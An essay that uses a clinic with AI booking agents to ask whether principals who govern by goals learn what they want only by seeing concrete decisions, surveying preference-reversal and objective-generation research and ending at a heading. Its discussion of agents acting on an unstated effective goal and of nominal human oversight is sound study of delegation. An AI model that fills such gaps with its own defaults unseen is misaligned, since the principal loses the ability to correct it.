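# Whether people who delegate discover their own goals only by seeing concrete decisions

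## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

In delegation, one person or body (the principal) has another (the agent) make or carry out decisions on its behalf. The agent may be an employee, a contractor, a government office or an AI system. Principals seldom look at each decision. Many govern by goals, which means they set aims and limits and leave the cases to their agents. One objection holds that this practice undermines itself, because people find out what they want by facing concrete tradeoffs, particular cases in which more of one thing they care about means less of another. On this view, a principal who never meets such a case goes on governing by goals that are out of date or were never finished.

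Suppose the director of a clinic tells a group of AI booking agents to shorten waiting times without lowering the quality of care. The director is the principal. One agent coordinates the work and gives each department's calendar to another agent, which passes the phone calls to a third. This is a delegation chain, and by the time the instruction reaches the agent that calls patients, it may have become "fill every cancelled slot within the hour". Then one week there are ten free appointments and fifteen patients who want them, ten routine ones who have waited twelve weeks and five urgent ones who have waited one. Should the urgent patients go first, even though the routine patients have waited longer?

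The instruction doesn't settle which patients to book. Whichever ten people go in, five stay on the list for another week, so the total waiting grows by five patient-weeks. But the average wait among the patients seen is twelve weeks if all ten are routine, and six and a half if urgent patients take five of the places. An agent that takes "waiting times" to mean that average will favour the new arrivals for a reason that has nothing to do with medicine. An agent that takes it to mean the longest wait on the list will favour the routine patients. "Quality of care" doesn't settle the choice either, since promptly examining a suspected tumour and ending three months of hip pain are both good care. The agents will still book someone, and the goal they in fact pursue when the instruction leaves the choice open is the effective goal. The director may not know what it is.

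The director's goal here is underspecified, meaning that it does not settle what to do in a case that arises. Goals can also be stale or mistaken. A stale goal is one she would change if she learned how circumstances, or her own concerns, had changed since she set it. For example, a neighbouring clinic might have closed and urgent referrals doubled. A mistaken goal is one she would reject if she saw what it leads to, even though it is clear and nothing has changed since she set it. For example, "Urgent patients always go first" makes the order of priority clear, but it lets the agents put off the same hip patient nine weeks in a row.

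These faults need different remedies. An agent could fill a gap by asking her who goes first. News can fix staleness, and she could learn of the closure from a monthly table of referrals that lists no individual bookings. Only a mistaken goal seems to require seeing what happens to a particular person. The claim that principals must see decisions is therefore easier to defend for mistaken goals than for gaps and staleness.

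### The four steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Before principals face decisions, their goals are incomplete.
2. Facing concrete tradeoffs completes those goals or changes them.
3. Nothing else does this as well.
4. So principals who govern by goals end up with goals that are stale or incomplete.

The gap in the director's instruction does not prove that she couldn't have written a fuller one. She may have had a firm view about hips and tumours and thought it too obvious to mention. A fair test would have her write the fullest rule she can before any patient arrives, then judge the fifteen cases, so that her verdicts could be compared with the rule. A close match would count against the argument. A mismatch would show that the rule was missing something only if it were larger than the disagreement between her own verdicts when she judged the same cases twice, a month apart.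 Preference experiments are needed to tell whether she held her verdict all along (a discovered preference) or formed it as she chose (a constructed one).

Principals who look through a hundred bookings and keep their original instruction would count against the claim that tradeoffs complete or change the goal. So would principals who revise their instruction no more than colleagues who saw no bookings over the same months. The comparison group is essential because people change their minds anyway. Changes with no consistent direction would also count against the claim. If the director favours the long waiters when she opens the hip patient's file first, and the urgent cases when she opens the tumour file first, she is responding to the order of the files and has learned nothing about what she wants.

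The claim depends mostly on whether anything else works as well as seeing concrete decisions. Alternatives include invented cases, a table of outcomes, an afternoon with patients' representatives, an agent that asks pointed questions, and advice from a director elsewhere who has been through the same thing. Any alternative that led principals to the same revisions, equally lasting and without taking more of their time, would refute the claim. The comparison has to include time because the director may have only an hour a week for all this, and some uses of that hour may improve her goals more than others.

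The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a principal who governs by goals meets no tradeoffs anywhere else. But the director may get complaints, argue with a consultant who is about to resign, or spend four months on another clinic's waiting list herself. Her agents may also bring her the awkward cases. It would be strong evidence against the conclusion if principals had stayed out of the decisions for years and still kept their goals up to date. Formal models of learning can help determine when revision stops. An incomplete goal also does the director no harm as long as the agents fill the gaps the way she would have. It becomes a problem only where the effective goal departs from what she would accept.

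The claim has two versions that are easily confused: a weak one, that seeing concrete decisions helps people discover their goals, and a strong one, that nothing else does. Refuting the weak version would take evidence that looking at decisions generally does nothing for people's goals or makes them worse, while a single good substitute would refute the strong version. In an intermediate version, nothing else works as well. This doesn't fully support the conclusion drawn from it, because a director who never looks at decisions would have worse goals than she could have had, but they may still be good enough to run a clinic on. The weak version implies that she should look at some bookings now and then, whereas the strong version implies that she should give up governing by goals, as should every minister and company board, which is a broad conclusion to rest on an argument about booking agents.

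### What "seeing" a decision can mean

"Seeing" a decision can mean at least three things: reading about it, making it oneself, or living with its result. The director reads about a decision when she finds in Friday's log that an agent moved a hip patient back a week to make room for a patient with a suspected tumour. She makes the decision herself if she sits at the booking desk and gives Thursday's last appointment to one of the two, knowing that the other will go home without one. She lives with the result when she meets the hip patient in the corridor in June, on crutches.

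Reading about a decision takes little effort and, unlike making it, doesn't force the reader to give anything up. When she makes the decision, though, she doesn't yet know how it will turn out. She learns that later by living with the result, but the result also depends on luck, since the patient might have ended up on crutches anyway.

Delegation removes these unevenly. A traveller whose agent books the flights no longer makes the decision but still sits through the six-hour layover. The clinic director also stops making the decisions, but she never experienced much of their results, because the patients do the waiting. How much effort the remedy takes therefore depends on which sense the argument relies on. If reading about decisions is enough, she can read a page of the log each week. If she has to make them, she needs to keep some bookings for herself. If she has to live with the results,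 she needs to spend time among patients, and no change to the software will help.

Approving an agent's proposal is hard to classify as either reading a decision or making one. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, describes a chief financial officer who clears seventeen agent recommendations after midnight, before an earnings call. The officer saw every decision, but Schrage asks whether they were still acting as the person who set the quarter's priorities, or only as a tired person who wanted the queue empty. An officer who revises one recommendation in seventeen defers to the agent about 94 percent of the time, and Schrage concedes that this figure can't distinguish an expert who rightly trusts a well-tuned agent from someone who has stopped paying attention. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, similarly argue that human oversight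 depends on whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest what the system proposes. The number of decisions someone has seen is therefore poor evidence that they learned anything from them.

### Why the question is pressing now

AI agents can now do long pieces of work between instructions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that public models' capabilities in work relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs alone, and agents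 are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR put the horizon of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, and the November update shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. A 16-hour task involves two working days of choices, and the person who delegates it may see none of them.

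The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A bigger reservation for the clinic is that the tasks behind METR's standing chart are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The director's instruction leaves most of the goal unstated. METR's November update added more open-ended work, and the results there were weaker. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. An agent's ability to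 finish a long software task doesn't prove that it would choose between hips and tumours as the director would wish.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno apply the term "AI delegation" only when someone adopts an AI system's output in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. They judge the evidence insufficient to tell how common this is, since most studies measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use. They also find almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to deliberate.

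The worry about the clinic is related to a larger one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling or any group of systems seeking power together. They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human labour and thought to run. AI that replaces this labour and thought weakens both people's control and the institutions' dependence on them. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't, and losing influence over one institution weakens people's influence over the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems faithful to their designers' intentions would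 not be enough to stop this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in such gradual scenarios, including theirs.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with power, meaning whether people's wishes still affect what happens, while the objection to governing by goals concerns the wishes themselves. If the objection is right, things can also go wrong when people keep all their formal powers but continue to use them for goals they would have dropped had they seen where those goals led.

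Schrage recently raised that worry. In his account, aligning an agent means fitting it to a "snapshot of the principal's stated preferences", and an agent that freezes the snapshot stops the person from becoming anyone they had not already committed to being. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Schrage is a fellow, wrote in an article on the paper that an agent perfectly aligned to yesterday's wishes can lock people into being who they were yesterday.

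Schrage offers an argument and a forecast, but no experiment. He predicts that people who use agents to skip deliberation will report rising satisfaction and productivity, and that both will be real. This makes his worry hard to test, because a contented director with short queues is no evidence against it. Evidence against it would be a director who hadn't looked at a booking in two years, was then shown a few hundred, and found nothing in her instructions to change.

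He also claims more than the four steps require. He thinks people make themselves through the commitments they keep, so there is no fixed self for an agent to copy. If he is right, the director's stale goal lags behind a preference she would have formed at the booking desk, not one she already has. In a different week, with different patients, she might have formed a different preference.

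## Are preferences there before a choice, or made by it?

When the clinic director judges the fifteen patients, she may be discovering a preference she already had or constructing one as she decides. The objection to governing by goals means something different in each case. Psychologists and economists have argued over this since the 1970s, mostly by studying choices about gambles, consumer goods and unpleasant noises.

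### The same bets, chosen and priced

If a preference exists before anyone asks about it, it should stay the same however they ask. Decision theorists call this procedure invariance. Equivalent ways of eliciting preferences, such as asking people to choose between options or to price each one, should put the options in the same order. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to weighing two objects. You can put them on either side of a pan balance or weigh each one on a sliding scale, and both methods will show the same object to be heavier.

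In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that choosing and pricing put gambles in different orders. They had noticed that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the chances of winning, while their prices mostly followed the sums at stake, so they designed pairs of bets that would pull the two apart. They used this pair on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in a study published in 1973, with chips worth 25 cents each:

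- The likely bet: 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- The long shot: 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

Each bet is worth nine chips on average. The gamblers first chose one and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often but priced the long shot higher 88 percent of the time. Among those who had chosen the likely bet, the figure was 87 percent, so knowing which bet someone had chosen would hardly have helped to predict which one they would price higher.

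The laboratory experiments of 1971 had already produced the pattern. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, gives the results as shares of all choices:

| Experiment | Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher | Choice and prices agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary payoffs, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Imaginary payoffs, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
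| Real payoffs, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

With real payoffs, reversals in one direction were more than six times as common as reversals in the other. Careless answers would explain some reversals in each direction, but they don't readily explain such a large difference.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They listed thirteen things that could have produced the reversals by accident, including that psychologists had run the experiments. In their own experiment, some people received a flat seven dollars and others played or sold the bets for real money. When people chose the bet they were more likely to win, they still put a higher price on the other bet 56 percent of the time in the flat-fee group and 70 percent of the time in the group playing for money. To test whether the word "sell" had made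 people haggle, Grether and Plott asked others for the exact sum that would leave them indifferent between the money and the bet. The rate of reversals was about the same.

A reversal can mean either of two things. Write H for the bet with the high chance of winning, L for the one with the low chance, and C<sub>H</sub> and C<sub>L</sub> for the prices a person puts on them. If a price is the sum that the person finds exactly as good as the bet, then someone who chooses H and prices L higher is committed to

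C<sub>H</sub> ~ H ≻ L ~ C<sub>L</sub> > C<sub>H</sub>

where ~ means "as good as" and ≻ means "preferred to". By this chain the smaller sum of money is better than the larger one. Either the person's preferences run in a circle, or the prices don't measure what the choices measure.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by adding a third option, a sum of cash between the person's two prices. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $8 and the likely bet at $3, and must then choose between the long shot and $5. If they take the $5, they overpriced the long shot relative to their own choices. Only 10 percent of the reversals were circular, and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of all the reversals.

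Slovic's explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the prize, because both are sums of money, and then adjust downward too little for the odds. When the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of money, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

The gamblers might have known what each bet was worth to them and priced it wrongly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec went further and argued that people often have no definite money value in mind, even for things they know well.

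"Coherent Arbitrariness" describes an experiment in which 55 business students were shown six products, among them wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each item for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose number was above the median offered between 57 and 107 percent more than the rest, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

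A keyboard has a market price that students might partly remember, so the next experiments used a high-pitched tone, like a broadcast warning signal, which has no market price. After hearing 30 seconds of it, some of the 132 participants answered a hypothetical question about whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others answered the same question about 50 cents, and the rest got no question. All of them then named, nine times, the smallest payment they would accept for hearing another 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. The gap did not narrow over the nine rounds, even though everyone knew what they were pricing.

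But within each group, the prices were sensible. People asked for more money to hear longer sounds, and their prices rose in similar proportions whatever the starting figure. An economist who saw only one group's prices could have drawn a normal supply curve and concluded that people had firm preferences. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination coherent arbitrariness. In their account, people begin with a range of acceptable values, almost anything can influence their first answer, and they then try to keep later answers consistent with it. In one experiment, everyone considered the same three starting figures, but in one of two opposite orders. By the third sound, people who had begun at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, while people who had begun at 10 cents asked for 45, even though they had just considered 90.

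In another version of the experiment, the students ranked the noise against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Their starting figure had moved their prices a good deal, but it made no detectable difference to where they ranked the noise. So they seem to have known roughly how annoying the noise was, but not how to convert that annoyance into money.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, presents three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after they had sampled it.

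Slovic, drawing on two decades of such research, concluded that people often construct their preferences as they answer. He opens with a story Tversky and Richard Thaler told in 1990 about three baseball umpires, who represent different views of how people know their values. One calls pitches as he sees them, as if values already exist and people read them with some error, like body temperature. Another calls them as they are, as if people know their values the way they know the multiplication table. The last says "They ain't nothing till I call them", as if people construct their values when asked, and Slovic thinks the evidence mostly favours this view.

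Slovic argues that people construct their preferences as they choose, but he limits this claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes, surgery and the environment. He says that people facing such choices start from a number and adjust it, ignore whatever the options have in common, or go by the attribute that matters most, rather than consult a master list of preferences. Slovic and two colleagues therefore advised economists who survey the public about the value of a wetland to see themselves "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

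### The case that the preferences were there already

Plott, whose own attempt to get rid of preference reversals had failed, became the best-known defender of the opposite view. His discovered preference hypothesis of 1996, as summarised in Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), is that everyone has coherent preferences but doesn't always act on them. People facing an unfamiliar task fall back on various biases. With enough practice and good enough reasons to take care, they come to make choices that reflect what they wanted all along. On this view, the experiments had mainly recorded mistakes that people make when they are new to a task.

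Some results fit this well. When people repeated one of the early gambling experiments for the sixth time, the prices they put on the gambles matched their choices more closely than before. Slovic reports that two later teams eliminated reversals altogether in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

*Preference Discovery*, a paper on how people learn their own tastes, credits Braga and Chris Starmer (2005) with distinguishing institutional learning, which is about one's circumstances, from value learning, which is about one's own tastes. Someone who stops overpricing a bet after losing several good offers may have learned only how the selling procedure works, and nothing about how much they like long shots. Similarly, the director at the booking desk may learn that patients who get less than a day's notice seldom turn up, or that she minds the twelve-week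 waits more than she had expected. Only the latter is a discovery about what she wants, but people who say that experience "teaches you your goals" often mean both.

Markets don't reliably produce even the practical kind of learning. Ariely's team repeated their noise experiment as an auction, in which groups of six to eight people bid to be paid for listening. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group converged, as they would if people were learning, but the figure they converged on depended on the price the group's members had first considered. For a minute of noise, the average bid was 67 cents among people who had first considered 10 cents and $2.11 among those who had first considered a dollar. In their own tests of Plott's hypothesis, Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of standard theory often persisted after repeated practice for real money.

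Kahneman objected instead that Plott's hypothesis let economics explain the choices that looked rational and left psychology to explain the deviations. He compared this to a science of vision that studied only illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People use blur as a cue to distance, which makes them overestimate distances in fog but helps them on clear days. If the director's verdicts become steady after a month at the booking desk, that doesn't show she had those preferences before she started. The steadiness also needs an explanation, and the first file she opened could have caused it.

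In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Simonson takes a more moderate position that is harder to dismiss. He accepts that construction often matters, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and tradeoffs, and their tendency to rely on whatever comparison is at hand. The noise experiments support this. People who can't say what a minute of screeching is worth in cents may still have definite feelings about it. Simonson also argues for inherent preferences, which he defines as stable components or dispositions that stay with a person over a long period, even before anyone tests for them.

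Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, a friendly commentary on Simonson's paper, prefer to speak only of dispositions. A child who has never eaten chocolate can have a liking for sweet things, and will choose chocolate over broccoli on first tasting both. The choice is new, but it didn't come from nowhere. They also point out that several famous demonstrations of construction depend on stable preferences of some kind. Adding a clearly worse option to a menu can draw people toward the option that beats it, but only if they already know which way is better. One way to combine the two views, which they take from Tversky and Simonson, is to write the value of an option x within a set of options S as

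V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

Here v(x) is what the option is worth to the person in any setting, g(x, S) is what this particular set of alternatives adds or takes away, and θ is the weight of the setting. If θ is zero, people's preferences all exist before the choice. As θ grows, the set of alternatives matters more. The dispute is then about the size of θ, which could differ from one kind of decision to the next. But Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently difficult to test whether any given choice came from a disposition or from its surroundings. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson in defense of construction theories, calls the idea of an inherent preference unclear and argues that these theories can accommodate stable preferences.

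### Stability that comes with hard choices

People may construct their preferences when they are new to something but already have them later on. Hoeffler and Ariely defend this middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), and they tested which kinds of experience bring about the change. Their main experiment used 84 students and annoying sounds that varied in loudness, length and the pay for hearing them. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and another also heard them. A third chose between pairs in which one sound was plainly the better deal, and a fourth chose between pairs that required a real tradeoff. Everyone then made 45 hard choices among ten new sounds and finally rated all ten.

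The study measured instability by how often a choice contradicted the person's own final ratings. Students who had begun by reading and listening contradicted their ratings in 35 percent of their first nine choices and 21 percent of their last nine. Every group improved significantly except the one with early practice at hard choices, whose members may have settled their preferences before the count began. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing tradeoffs stabilises preferences fastest. This is the most direct support in this literature for the objection to governing by goals, but it is weaker than it sounds, since none of their planned comparisons between the groups' total contradictions was statistically significant.

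Students who had started with easy choices were more confident in their later preferences than students who had started with hard ones, but they were no more consistent. If the director's agents bring her only bookings with an obvious answer, she might become convinced that she knows her priorities without ever having tested them.

In their next experiment, half of 182 students chose between two products such as bicycles or microwaves, and the other half read the same information without choosing. All of them then rated how important each feature was and gave the range around that rating they would accept. The students who had chosen gave narrower ranges, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a third experiment, 39 students chose among microwaves twelve times, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60 percent in the first half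 to 49 percent in the second. Some of this drop may have occurred only because the later choices were closer in time to the ratings, and no comparison group rated the microwaves without choosing first.

Even if the stabilising effect is real, it wouldn't settle whether people found their preferences or made them, because both camps expect it. Plott holds that beginners become steady as they discover what they want. In Ariely's noise experiments, listeners became steady as soon as they had a first answer to be consistent with, and that answer had come from an arbitrary number. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give people different starting points and see whether their answers converge. The answers didn't converge in the noise experiments, but each session lasted only about 25 minutes, and Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed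 Preferences*, treat preferences that arise in this way as short-lived.

Hoeffler and Ariely also mention a kind of change they did not study, in which people come to want a different tradeoff rather than becoming more certain of the one they wanted at the start. For example, few people like their first sip of beer, but many who keep drinking it come to prefer bitter beers.

### A self to be true to

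Kahneman had criticised the idea that people have rational preferences hidden beneath their behaviour, but he also supported policies that help people choose as they would "really" want to. Sugden thought these positions were inconsistent and told Kahneman so by email in 2015. Their exchange, which Sugden published after Kahneman's death, comes close to providing a practical test of whether someone has a preference to discover.

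Kahneman replied that people often feel that some of their answers express their "true self" better than others. For example, people who first say they wouldn't replace a lost theatre ticket often say they would still buy a ticket if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who are asked about the cash first say they would buy a ticket in both cases. Kahneman inferred, from what he called informal observation, that people trust the answer they give when they think of the loss as money.

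Other conflicts don't resolve like this. People prefer one public health option when its results are described as lives saved, and another when the same results are described as lives lost. Kahneman found that people who saw both of their answers side by side were dumbfounded, and that neither answer struck them as more their own. He thought that the true self has no answer in such cases.

Sugden infers from this that a person has a true preference about something if they can say which framing of the question best expresses them, and if they would give the same answer however this second question was framed. He doubts that many people meet this condition often, and he finds the idea of a true self problematic. Kahneman thought such preferences were common enough to guide policy. Both regarded their disagreement as largely factual, but their exchange contains no experiment that would settle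 it.

The director could test this on herself. One agent describes the fifteen patients as ten she can see this week, and another describes the same fifteen as five she will turn away. If her choices differ, she compares them. She may say at once that one was a mistake. If she can't, seeing more cases in either format won't uncover her preference, because she doesn't have one on that point.

### What the dispute changes for a principal

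If preferences exist before a choice, a director who sees no bookings doesn't know a fact about herself. Her agents can get that fact wrong, and other people can help her discover it, perhaps from the bookings she made in the years before she delegated them. This makes it fairly easy to accept the objection's premise that goals are incomplete. But it makes it harder to defend the premise that nothing else works as well as seeing decisions, since people can usually establish a fact in more than one way.

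If the director would construct her preference only on seeing the files, there may be no fact yet about what she prefers. Agents who book the hip patients first are then not misreading her wishes, because she has none on the matter. When she looks at the files, she finishes the goal instead of finding it, with help from whoever prepared them. The philosopher Douglas MacLean made the same point about doctors. Slovic reports his conclusion that when patients form their preferences while a doctor informs them and lays out the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences, not just supplying facts. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. An AI agent that asks the director "Shall I give the slot to the man who has waited twelve weeks?" is in the doctor's position. It could equally have asked whether to keep a woman with a suspected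 tumour waiting another week, and the director's preference may depend on which question it asks.

If choices create preferences, someone still has to decide how many weeks of hip pain weigh as much as one week of fear about a tumour. A director who never looks at concrete decisions leaves this to the agents' defaults, though she isn't missing any knowledge of herself. Whether she should mind depends on whether the decision was hers to make, which is a matter of responsibility more than of self-knowledge. It also becomes less clear when a goal is stale, because if her reaction to news depends on how she hears it, the same goal may be stale after she hears it one way and fine after she hears it another.

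The experiments suggest that each side is right about a different part of a goal. People knew that they preferred the better wine and the shorter noise, and arbitrary numbers did not change this, but they did not know how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Principals' instructions likewise give aims without specifying the trade-off between them, as in "Shorten waiting times without lowering the quality of care." Principals are therefore most likely to construct a preference when a decision requires a trade-off that their instructions don't specify.

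### From bets to organisations

Some of the research that Slovic reviews is closer to a principal's work than pricing noises is. In a 1988 study by Slovic, Tversky and Shmuel Sattath, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 percent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People give more weight to the most important attribute, which is also the easiest to defend, when they choose than when they have to supply a number.

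This is a problem for the objection to governing by goals. A minister who sets a maximum cost per life saved is doing something like filling in the missing figure, while one who reviews individual road schemes is choosing. We should expect the two methods to give very different answers, even if the minister learns nothing in between. So a principal's wish to change the rule after looking at real cases doesn't by itself show that the cases revealed a truer goal. Slovic says explicitly that calling a price too high relative to a choice doesn't make the choice the true preference. A fair comparison of the director's written rule with her verdicts on patients would have to allow for this effect as well as her ordinary inconsistency. She could, for example, state the rule both as a number and as a set of choices between invented patients before she sees any real ones.

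In other respects, laboratory experiments probably make a principal's goals look more unsettled than they are. The volunteers were mostly students encountering a product or a noise for the first time, whereas a director may have spent twenty years among patients. If Hoeffler and Ariely are right, she has already settled how she makes many tradeoffs, though not those raised by a new treatment or booking system. Much of what she learns from cases is also factual. How much a twelve-week wait harms a hip patient is a medical question, and her aims should depend on the answer. A student who asks for 60 cents to hear a noise has no comparable fact to check that price against.

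Organisations are also worse placed to correct inconsistent choices than participants in the laboratory markets where reversals disappeared. Those markets penalised inconsistency at once, while a clinic that favours urgent patients in March and those who have waited longest in April may never find out. The director's first ruling on a hard case can also be written into the agents' instructions and settle the next thousand bookings. An audit would find those bookings consistent even if the ruling depended on the tumour file being on top that day.

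## Can people state their aims before they see any options?

"Shorten waiting times without lowering the quality of care" contains two aims. The clinic director probably has a dozen more, such as keeping her receptionists from resigning and not sending frail patients home after dark. If she could list them all before anyone rang for an appointment, her agents could work from the list, and the objection to governing by goals would be much weaker. Researchers who study decisions have found that people can usually write only about half of such a list unaided.

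Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to imagine they had not yet chosen a business school. Each student wrote down every objective that mattered to the choice, then ticked the relevant ones on a master list of 28, which included personal growth, the range of electives and location. The students then marked which of the ticked items matched something they had written themselves, and ranked the ten most important. The 62 who completed the forms correctly had listed 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6, but matched only 6.0 of these to their own lists and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw them. In their own lists, 71 percent had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10 percent had left out the one they ranked first.

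The rankings are evidence against the possibility that some students ticked objectives they hardly cared about because the list was long. So is a second experiment, in which executive MBA students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In that experiment, 35 percent had failed to think of their most important objective. Laziness doesn't explain the omissions well either, since the students in the first experiment who wrote the shortest lists didn't recognise the most new items.

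These students had all chosen a school already. Bond and colleagues also studied 28 first-year students who were still looking for summer internships. They gave the students a week to think, sent a reminder partway through and encouraged them to consult other people. Even so, the students wrote down fewer than half of the objectives they later called relevant, 6.8 out of 14.8. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 and their own at 7.4. They rated a decoy that none of them had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees, at only 2.9, so they weren't rating everything highly.

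Experienced managers did no better than the students. In 1995, Ralph Keeney began working with Seagate, a disk drive maker that was building a software company from about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked them about customers, shareholders and society, and sent them written lists to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 percent, and only one had named more than half. The managers agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because an executive can accept a colleague's aim without having held it before. But the executives were in a position closer to the clinic director's, because they were setting goals for decisions other people would make.

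Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. A student who forgets to list "location" may still balk at an offer from a school two thousand miles from home. People who choose for themselves may remember a forgotten aim when they see an option that conflicts with it. An agent working only from the written list has no such chance, so an omission that is harmless for the student could seriously harm the director's patients.

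### Prompts that show no options

The students found their missing aims in a list of aims, without looking at any particular school. They had also been through the real choice not long before, with all its tradeoffs, and still left out half of what mattered to them. So their results don't show that the director should look at some bookings.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, checked whether having made a decision helps people list their objectives. Of the 295 MBA students in their largest experiment, 141 had recently chosen an internship and 154 were still looking. Those who had chosen listed 6.22 objectives on average and those still looking listed 6.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. If facing tradeoffs helps people find goals they had missed, the students who had chosen should have had longer lists. The test isn't clean,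 because the students still looking may have already weighed several offers.

The same students then had another go at their lists, after reading one of six requests chosen at random:

| Request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
| A warning that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives | 2.77 |
| The warning, and a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
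| The warning, and a request for at least six more | 3.90 |
| The warning, and a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |
| The warning, and four category names | 3.56 |

When students were simply asked to review their lists, four in five added no objectives. A few sentences of warning led students to add nearly three on average. They rated the additions almost as highly as their original objectives, 7.23 against 7.28 on a nine-point scale, so they weren't just padding their lists. Some students who had to add nine more may have split one aim into several.

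Bond and colleagues think people stop too soon and search too narrowly. When they sorted the earlier students' objectives into four categories, they found that people had listed many from one category and hardly any from another. Category names can help. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic, then added an average of 4.5 more under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". But another group, given headings from the start, wrote longer lists than students without headings and still missed just as many items on the master list. The headings may have helped the doctoral students partly by giving them another attempt. Students who saw four sample objectives missed more of the master list than students who saw none, perhaps because they kept thinking along the lines of the examples.

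These experiments refute the strong version of the objection, that people can find missing aims only through concrete decisions. A warning or a list to tick helped people find aims they considered important, without showing them any options. The experiments don't settle whether looking at options would have worked better, because no group spent the same time reading real internship offers. The master lists also drew on other people's decisions. Bond and colleagues wrote the business-school list partly by talking to earlier MBA students, who had faced the same choice. Someone may need to have faced such decisions, but it doesn't have to be the person whose goals are incomplete.

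An AI system could also draft the list. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini, a small model that is now far out of date, for objectives for six organisational and policy decisions on which decision analysts had already published objectives. They gave its lists a median score of only 2.75 out of 7 for completeness. For evacuating tall buildings, the model left out the risks to rescuers. But Keeney, who had done the published work on evacuations, told them that both of the model's lists were "better than most individuals could create", though he would not have used either for a formal analysis. The director doesn't need a list of that standard, since she only has to recognise her own aims when she reads them.

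### Stating values first

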